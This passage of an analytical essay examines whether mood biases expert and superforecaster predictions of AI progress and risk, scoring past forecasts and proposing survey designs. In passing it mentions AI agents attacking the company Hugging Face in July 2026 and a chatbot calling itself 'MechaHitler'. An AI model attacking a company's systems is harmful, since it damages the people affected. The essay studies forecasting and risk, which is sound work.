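Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move than the HLMI date, which was 38 years away. But HLMI also moved more proportionally, because the wait for it shrank by about a third, and a one-year shift is a smaller fraction of the wait for the tasks. Excitement may affect answers to vague, distant questions more than answers to concrete ones. Alternatively, the new chatbots may have changed researchers' view of how far existing methods could go, which would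 matter more for HLMI than for folding laundry.

Estimates of harm did not rise as HLMI came closer, which seems odd if faster progress leaves less time to prepare. LEAP's respondents think it does. In the ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

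That contrast is much sharper than a move from 2060 to 2047. The AI Impacts questions also have no deadline, so a researcher who was already sure that HLMI would come eventually might see no reason to change her estimate of the harm. The flat medians of 2023 may therefore be consistent with the earlier dates. But excitement about progress and fear of its consequences need separate treatment, because if mood affected the answers in 2023, it changed the dates and not the typical estimate of harm.

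### The same people, asked twice

Most of these comparisons involve different people in each year, but Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts from the same people. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, received 84 replies and matched 49 people's forecasts from both years. As a group, those 49 moved their forecast date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076.

The new respondents in 2019 gave almost the same date as the 2016 sample, 2060 compared with 2058 when calculated by the same method. Comparing only the two full samples therefore doesn't show the 14-year change among the matched respondents. That change was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

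Forecasts for nearer milestones moved the other way. In 2016, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, the date was 2034. General optimism about AI should have made both the nearer and the more distant dates earlier. The survey researchers suggest that advances in language technology may explain the earlier bestseller date. If so, the experts were responding to evidence about that task.

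Some changes in who answers the survey would have little effect on the average forecast. In the 2023 survey, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. If their share of the sample rose by 15 percentage points, the average date would be only 1.65 years earlier (0.15 × 11), which is too little to account for the 13-year shift after 2022.

Other changes in the sample are harder to assess. The 2024 survey had a response rate of 10%, and it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples. Field found industry professionals much less worried about catastrophe than safety researchers. If the sample now includes fewer of these less worried industry researchers, measured worry could rise without anyone becoming more worried. Sarma and colleagues also warn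 that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

LEAP questions the same panel repeatedly, so it can follow individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first question LEAP repeated, which was about AI's overall impact on society. Panellists answered it in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

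This repeat can show whether panellists came to expect a larger impact, but not whether they became more fearful, because a technology that cured most diseases and one that caused a catastrophe would both have a very large impact. Both rounds took place before the security incidents of July 2026, so they can't show whether those incidents changed panellists' answers.

### Two panels of forecasters, four years apart

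Forecasters in XPT in 2022 and in the ninth wave of LEAP in 2026 estimated the probability of almost the same catastrophe. ChatGPT, the open letters and several generations of models appeared in between. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from 2.1% to 2.4%, while the median expert's fell from 12% to 5%.

That fall probably has more to do with who was recruited than with experts becoming less worried. XPT had only a few dozen AI experts, and its organisers had found participants partly through organisations that work on existential risk. LEAP's experts include economists and people from industry and policy. The choice of panel matters a great deal, because disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

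The superforecasters are a better guide to change over time because organisers choose them by a more consistent standard. But the membership of the two panels differed, and matching medians may hide changes in both directions. Few participants changed their minds during XPT, and after months of argument with money at stake, the gap between superforecasters and experts was almost as wide as before.

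The LEAP estimates are much lower for nearer dates. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1% and 0.88%, Insider.gr reports. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

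### After the incidents of summer 2026

The ninth wave closed on 10 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its answers can serve as a baseline for measuring how the incidents affected experts' views, but only if the same panel answers the risk questions again. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to devote its next wave to the benefits of AI, and no later wave appears to have repeated the risk questions.

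The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, compared with 29% who expected it to be bad.

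We can't tell whether the incidents made them more worried without an earlier round of the same poll. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years. The difference is small, the questions were not the same, and with 103 respondents the sampling error alone is nearly ten points in either direction.

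Most of the estimates in the news that autumn came from individuals. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that safety teams were over-represented, and that those who agreed to talk tended to have something to say.

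AI Impacts' median of 10% appeared in the same weeks, but respondents had given their answers 19 months before the attack on Hugging Face. A reader could easily have mistaken the figure for a reaction to the summer's events. It is also similar to Hubinger's September estimate, but he meant extinction within a decade, while the AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes outcomes short of extinction.

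### Wording can matter more than the year

The wording of a question can change forecasts of arrival dates by more than the events of 2023 did. AI Impacts asks some respondents which years match a list of probabilities, and others which probabilities match a list of years. In 2023, the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years and the second within 34, a larger gap than the 13-year change since 2022.

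There is an even larger gap between the survey's answers about tasks and its answers about occupations. In 2023, researchers expected a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They expected the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2024 survey they were still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues suggest several partial explanations, such as respondents thinking of occupations as involving more physical work, but they don't know what causes the gap.

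Estimates of harm are just as sensitive to wording. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. The median was only 5% for a question about AI causing the same outcome by any route, which can't be less likely. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The median differed as much between these two questions as it did between the last two surveys, which were 14 months apart.

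The changes over time are still meaningful despite these effects. If the wording stays the same, it should affect each year's answers by the same amount. The move to earlier dates after 2022 is also visible despite the difference in format, because even the more cautious format gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Wording is most misleading when someone compares different surveys or treats one figure as what experts really believe.

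The numerical format may matter most for very small probabilities. In an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with members of the public, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When others answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Experts may be less easily influenced, but few have practice with such small probabilities.

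Experts can also mean very different things by "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, in which a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If business continued as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance each of causing such a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would exceed 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance to an event that had to kill only 50 people and had twenty more years to happen. The Delphi risks surely overlap, and they include slow harms such as inequality, but the contrast shows that the choice of panel and question can change an estimate greatly in calm months.

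The wording of LEAP's scenario question caused a dispute in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had described three speeds of AI progress up to 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that each one best matched reality. It first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, objected that the question had not asked for that probability. The institute changed the text, and *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

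The two statements can differ widely. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 25%. An expert who thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid should also answer 25%. A later change in the 23% could mean that panellists had changed their view of AI or only their view of one another.

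A more basic objection is that asking about extinction suggests the idea to respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the AI Impacts survey frames the question. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. The two results don't contradict each other, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation in daily life. But a survey that asks people to rate a danger doesn't measure how often they think about it, and a change of mood might affect that before it affects their ratings.

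### People who worry about everything

XPT's organisers found that participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. A participant's general outlook may be influencing all three estimates.

One explanation is general pessimism, which might lead a forecaster to overestimate every danger. Lasting pessimism would explain why people disagree with one another, but not why their answers change from year to year. If the pessimism came from the mood of the time, estimates of unrelated risks should rise together after a summer of frightening news, even if that news was only about AI.

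The same pattern could come from shared reasons. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also expect it to help terrorists design a pathogen or to speed up a nuclear crisis. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has a reason to worry about all three. LEAP respondents who attributed a large share of total catastrophic risk to AI gave the first kind of reason, arguing that AI was becoming involved in every path to catastrophe, so that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow.

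Personal habits with numbers could also contribute to the correlation between people's estimates of different risks. Someone who never writes anything below 1% will give higher estimates for every rare disaster than someone used to thinking in millionths, even if both feel equally calm and have the same reasons.

Asking about asteroids and volcanic eruptions could help separate these explanations, because AI does little to make either more likely. If people who worry about AI also give higher odds to a supervolcano, entanglement can't be the reason, and pessimism or number habits become more likely explanations. Asking for rankings as well as probabilities would reduce the influence of number habits.

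The LEAP results suggest that general pessimism can't explain the differences between groups. Superforecasters gave about half the experts' estimate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but a higher estimate for an event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. If they were simply less pessimistic than the experts, they would have given lower estimates for both.

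## How have the AI forecasts that came due turned out?

Researchers have asked experts about the risks of AI and also about when it would manage particular tasks or reach particular test scores. Many of the forecast dates have passed, which allows a first attempt at the second part of the test, whether forecasts err in the direction of the mood. Nearly all of these forecasts are about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Applying their record, good or bad, to estimates of harm requires further argument.

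It is safer to call a wrong capability forecast "too fast" or "too slow" than "optimistic" or "pessimistic", because people who fear AI and people who invest in it disagree about whether faster progress would make the future better.

### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance that it was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year.

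Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the median answers six and a half years after the survey, but scored each forecast at 5.5 years. He judged that AI had managed 10 of the 32 tasks, while the experts' answers implied about 9. He had to rely on what labs had made public, and thought the true number could be from 7 to 15.

The experts' Brier score was 0.19. Levermore compares this with the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%, but giving every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) is a harder baseline to beat and would have scored 0.22. The experts therefore gained only a little from knowing which tasks were easier. They did know something about this, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks.

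He also tested whether the experts' dates were too early or too late overall by shifting them all and scoring them again. The original dates scored better than all four shifted versions. Making every date 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner gave scores of 0.26 and 0.27, though his summary and main text differ on which is which. A factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.21 for sooner ones.

This check is crude because Levermore uses only the latest probability whose date has passed. Suppose the experts gave a task a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 5. At 5.5 years, he counts that as a 50% forecast. If we make the dates 1.2 times later, the 50% mark moves to year 6, and he counts the forecast as 10%. For a task that AI has managed, the score worsens from 0.25 to 0.81. Most tasks had a probability for year 5, so even a small delay moves many of these probabilities past the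 cut-off at once. That probably explains why slightly later dates did so much worse than slightly sooner ones. The check suggests that the experts weren't far off in either direction, but it could easily miss a small bias.

The overall result also includes errors in opposite directions that partly cancel out. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The experts answered a few months after the program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go. If that success influenced their answers, we would expect them to be overconfident about games, but extending the recent trend in game playing would have led to the same mistake.

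Other respondents in 2016 estimated the chance that AI could do each task within ten years, and those forecasts came due in 2026. Scoring them would also help settle which question wording produces more accurate forecasts. For writing a top-forty hit, respondents who named dates gave AI a 50% chance within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 27.5%.

### The tournament of 2022

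By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
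| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so the results are not independent. If they were, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. However closely the results are linked, all four together can't be likelier than the least likely one, so the chance is at most 8.6% by the experts' figures and 2.3% by the superforecasters'. AI progress clearly surprised both groups, but the four results may reflect only one surprise.

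Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

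In both fields, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their higher expectations fit Tichy's finding that specialists are hopeful about their own technology. Enthusiasm may also have contributed to the climate errors, since the United States passed large subsidies for both technologies in August 2022, during the tournament. However, the subsidies were also real evidence that progress would speed up.

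Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula. To tell whether forecasters were following the mood or extrapolating from trends, we would need the same comparison on the AI questions alone.

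The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views of long-run risk. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give no reason to trust the worried participants more or less than the unworried ones. But with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on measured accuracy, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

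### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

If excitement about AI leads people to forecast progress that is too fast, people who expect AI to transform the world soon should make that error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the survey forecasts of 421 such people, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

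| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
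| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Of the five test-score forecasts, only the one for software clearly overestimated progress. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because it started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the test scores as those who expected it later.

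The forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They were worried themselves, so they may have projected their feelings onto others, as the mug owners did in Loewenstein's review.

Epoch AI's data on FrontierMath also include a small natural experiment. While people were submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. The news made the forecasts more accurate, but people seem to have overreacted slightly.

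Excitement is one possible reason, but forecasters could instead have overshot because they started from a figure that was too high. The 25% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, gave o3 about 18.7%. The people who answered early may also have differed from those who answered late.

Most of LEAP's questions have not come due, but some forecasts already look too slow. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the previous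 leaders solved one each. On a test of that size, the experts' 14% forecast for 2026 meant solving about two problems.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

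These early results are biased toward finding that forecasts were too slow. If a forecaster expects a record of 3.4 hours by December and the record reaches 5 hours in June, we know at once that her forecast was too slow. But if she expected 10 hours, we have to wait until the end of the year to know whether it was too fast. The same caution applies to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), in which a METR forecaster decided within weeks that her predictions about software engineering for 2026 were "much too conservative".

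One LEAP question was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster chose 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. *The copier line*, a later analysis of the scores, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute considers them closer to a tie than a clear win for AI. The question remains open, but the superforecasters' early date looks more plausible than the later ones.

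### *AI 2027*, graded by its own writers

The scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and included many measurable predictions for the rest of that year. Its writers graded these themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each prediction, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65.

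For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion a year, reaching roughly $20 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where the scenario did well, so the writers averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average of the 15 would have been 0.75 and the median 0.84, both more favorable to the scenario than the figure the writers reported.

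Some of their other decisions were more generous. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally published. That graph contained an error, and progress ran at 1.04 times the pace projected by the model behind it. An outside scorer would probably have held them to the published graph. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project also argued that it may have marked its forecast of how much AI speeds up research too harshly, because a study published after the scenario had led it to lower its estimate of the starting point, but a wrong starting point is also a forecasting mistake.

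The prose predictions were easier to grade generously, and the writers judged most of them to be on pace, often with comments such as "seems fairly accurate". They acknowledged that the race between companies was closer than they had predicted, with the front-runner ahead by zero to two months instead of three to nine. They were unsure whether the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" contradicted their prediction that extreme incidents would stop.

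*AI 2027* is the clearest case here of a forecast that was too fast, and its writers published it in a year of excitement about AI. That mood may not have misled them, since they had expected rapid progress before that year. During 2025 they moved their dates later, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they moved them slightly earlier.

A more detached method also went wrong, in the other direction. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra modeled when training human-level AI would become affordable. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the true rate was about 200%, according to a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander that a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted on the forum LessWrong. Over five years, algorithms would improve less than fourfold at 30% a year and more than 240-fold at 200%.

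### Always about twenty years away

Most older predictions of human-level AI were too early. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, some from as early as the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The dates in all such predictions made before 1990 have passed.

If predictions followed the mood, people should have named nearer dates during booms and more distant ones during the "AI winters", when funding and confidence collapsed. A constant distance of twenty years looks more like a habit. A date that far away can still interest an audience, but the predictor needn't explain what to do next. But this pattern covers only part of the sample, and the other predictions may have moved with the mood. People may also be more likely to publish a date when they are excited.

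Always saying "twenty years" can be rational. Someone who gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will, until it arrives, see about a 50% chance of it arriving within the next twenty years. But after several decades without success, she should start to wonder whether 3.4% is too high.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast of the time until HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 18 at the end of 2024, rather than staying constant. Only the medians from the last two surveys fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range.

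### What the errors suggest about mood

Most forecasters in 2022 and after underestimated AI progress, even though enthusiasm for AI was growing. If their forecasts had only reflected that enthusiasm, they would probably have been too high.

This doesn't rule out every influence of mood. Suppose forecasters predict a test score 20 points too low in a calm year and 10 points too low in an excited one, although the available evidence is equally good in both. Excitement would then have raised their forecasts, even though both were too low. To detect this, we need to compare errors from calm and excited periods, as in the regression described earlier. The FrontierMath forecasts come closest to allowing that comparison, but they cover only one question over a few weeks.

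XPT's participants predicted progress that was too slow in AI, but they predicted fast progress in climate technology. Fear of looking foolish after a wrong, dramatic prediction might explain the AI forecasts, but a generally cautious person should have predicted slow progress in both fields.

Forecasters anchoring on the past pace of change would explain some of the evidence better. People who expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple were extending growth rates they knew, but revenue grew almost fivefold. On Cybench, however, some respondents expected too little progress because they ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the test was hard.

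A sceptical professional culture could have the same effect. XPT closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, but image generators and language models had already caused excitement. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that one team acknowledged the new models were impressive but recalled some 75 years of optimistic predictions that had underrated the obstacles. Forecasters who had learned from the failures Armstrong and Sotala collected may have corrected too far. Between November 2022 and February 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, the median forecast among 78 of the tournament's superforecasters was only a 13% chance that AI able to fully replace human labour would exist by 2070.

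Superforecasters' predictions of slow AI progress could still fit sentiment projection if, as a group, they were sceptical about AI while the public was excited. Their forecasts would then reflect their own group's mood. Nobody measured that mood separately, so we can't tell from the XPT results whether this happened.

How forecasters revise their views could help separate these explanations. LEAP asked about AI's social impact in both 2025 and 2026, using a scale where 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average expected impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. If outcomes keep exceeding the raised forecasts, that would point to anchoring. If outcomes fall short of forecasts made after an exciting announcement, that would point to excitement.

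So far, whether forecasts were too high or too low has depended more on who made them than on when. In 2025, *AI 2027* predicted too much progress, the AI Digest's readers were roughly right about test scores, and LEAP's experts expected too little progress on the programming test. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of the predictions of AI company heads. These forecasters were all following the same news, so lasting differences in outlook explain the spread better than the mood of the year does.

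### From capabilities to harm

An estimate of AI risk combines a forecast of capabilities with a judgement about what would follow. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2050 and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Her overall estimate is 5%. If she finds that her capability forecasts have been too slow and raises the first figure to 90%, her overall estimate becomes 9%. The second figure, on which worried and unworried experts disagree most, has not been tested. Faster progress might raise it by leaving less time for safety work, but the test scores are not evidence that it would.

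Skill in one subject may not extend to another either. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* scored political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

The AI Digest survey's questions most closely related to risk were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and a company's rating of a danger is only a distant proxy for actual harm.

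## How could the test be run on forecasts of AI risk?

Nobody will ever be able to score a set of extinction forecasts, but researchers could look for sentiment projection by scoring forecasts of smaller harms, questioning the same people before and after a shock, looking for predictable patterns in how people revise their estimates, or changing forecasters' mood in an experiment.

### Scoring near-term harm questions

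Researchers could use the regression for old scenario studies, which relates signed error to sentiment, on forecasts of whether AI harms will happen within a few years. They would need forecasts made in many different months, the outcomes, a baseline forecast and a monthly index of sentiment.

LEAP's ninth wave included some suitable questions. One was about yearly losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median expert's forecasts for two speeds of AI progress. The table compares these forecasts with a baseline in which losses keep growing by about 27% a year, as they did from 2022 to 2025.

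| Forecast of losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth since 2022 continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

If progress is slow and losses in 2028 are $46 billion, the experts' forecast of $35 billion will have a signed error of +$11 billion, where the plus sign means the forecast was too optimistic. The baseline's error will be only +$3 billion, so extrapolation could not explain most of the experts' optimism.

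Another question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a scorer who wrote the rules afterwards could easily have counted it.

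It's also unclear whether a government restriction on AI would be good or bad news. A worried expert might expect governments to act, or might be worried because she expects them not to. Researchers should therefore score forecasts of restrictions separately and not count them as forecasts of harm.

Researchers should choose the mood index before they see any forecast errors, and it should measure fear of catastrophe in particular. An index that counted every anxious word in news about AI would mix that fear with investors' worries. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) noted on 25 September that AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream" in the previous couple of weeks, but it also describes how investors' worries had changed over about two years. Investors first feared that AI would not work well enough, then that it worked so well it would ruin software firms, and then that AI shares were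 overpriced.

Researchers need many questions with different outcomes, because a single question, even if asked in many months, has only one outcome to compare the answers with. If panellists forecast the losses for 2028 in ten different months, their errors will differ only because their forecasts do. The regression would show whether the forecasts moved with the mood, but not whether prospects had really changed between those months.

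The Delphi study of 272 experts has the same problem. Its thresholds for deaths and losses are fairly easy to check, but IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that all three rounds took place in late 2025, so the study captures the mood at only one point in time. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers also warned against combining the probabilities, because the risks overlap. One large cyberattack, for example, could settle several of the questions at once.

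Mistakes about capabilities could also look like an effect of mood. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. If faster progress brings more harm, these groups will forecast too little harm even if mood doesn't affect their forecasts. LEAP has separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, which helps because a scorer can use the forecasts that match the actual speed.

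If sentiment projection occurs, the slope should stay positive after the scorer accounts for the baseline's errors and for mistakes about capabilities. A slope near zero across many questions would be evidence against sentiment projection.

### Following the same people across a shock

LEAP's ninth wave could provide a baseline for comparing forecasts made before and after the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers would ask the same panellists the same questions again, and compare only those who answered both times, in case worried panellists are more likely to return.

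A rise in the estimates would not by itself show sentiment projection, because the attack was also evidence about AI risk. The comparison therefore needs some questions on which the attack is evidence, such as whether AI agents will break into another company by 2028, and some on which it isn't, such as the chance of a huge volcanic eruption. It would also help to include AI questions on which the attack is little evidence, such as how many new drugs with dangerous side effects AI will discover. Specialists who aren't on the panel should sort the questions before anyone sees the new answers.

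If the average estimate rose by 12 points on the break-in question, 5 points on the drug question and 1 point on the volcano question, general gloom might account for about 1 point of the 12-point rise and gloom about AI for another 4. New evidence could explain the remaining 7. If estimates rose only on the first group of questions, that would count against sentiment projection. In practice, researchers should compare changes in odds, because a rise of 5 points means much more at 2% than at 50%.

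LEAP already includes a question that could roughly serve as the unrelated one. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 5% chance of one caused by AI. If both figures rose by about the same amount after the attack, the panellists would have become more worried about AI but not about other causes. If the gap widened, general gloom would be a likelier explanation, although some experts might think AI makes other disasters worse.

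The shocks of 2026 also differed in how much evidence they contained. The attack in July showed what AI agents could do. The alarm in September, as Clark Center Forum describes, followed statements by current and former Anthropic employees who thought AI might wipe out humanity. Those statements were also evidence, since insiders may know things that others don't, but AI experts probably learned less from them than from the attack. Surveys in June, August and October could have compared the reactions to the two events, but a single survey now would mix them.

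Public alarm can also give people a good reason to worry less. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six experts who were worried about AI risk lowered their estimates of it during a project in spring 2023. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. If many experts reason this way, frightening news could raise their estimates while the public reaction lowers them, and the average might not move. Researchers should therefore ask panellists to explain each revision.

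One weakness of this design is that everyone experiences the shock, so no group remains in the old mood. To prepare for future shocks, organisers could spread each survey over several weeks and randomly assign each respondent a week. If a shock came halfway through, the people who had already answered would be a comparison group. Researchers could also much more easily tell a reaction to the shock from a slow drift in opinion.

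### Testing revisions without waiting for outcomes

A rational forecaster can't expect her own probability to be higher next month than it is today, a rule called the martingale property. If she expects it to average 10% next month, she already has reason to put it at 10% now. She can still change her mind often, and even know which direction is more likely, as long as the possible rises and falls balance when weighted by their probabilities.

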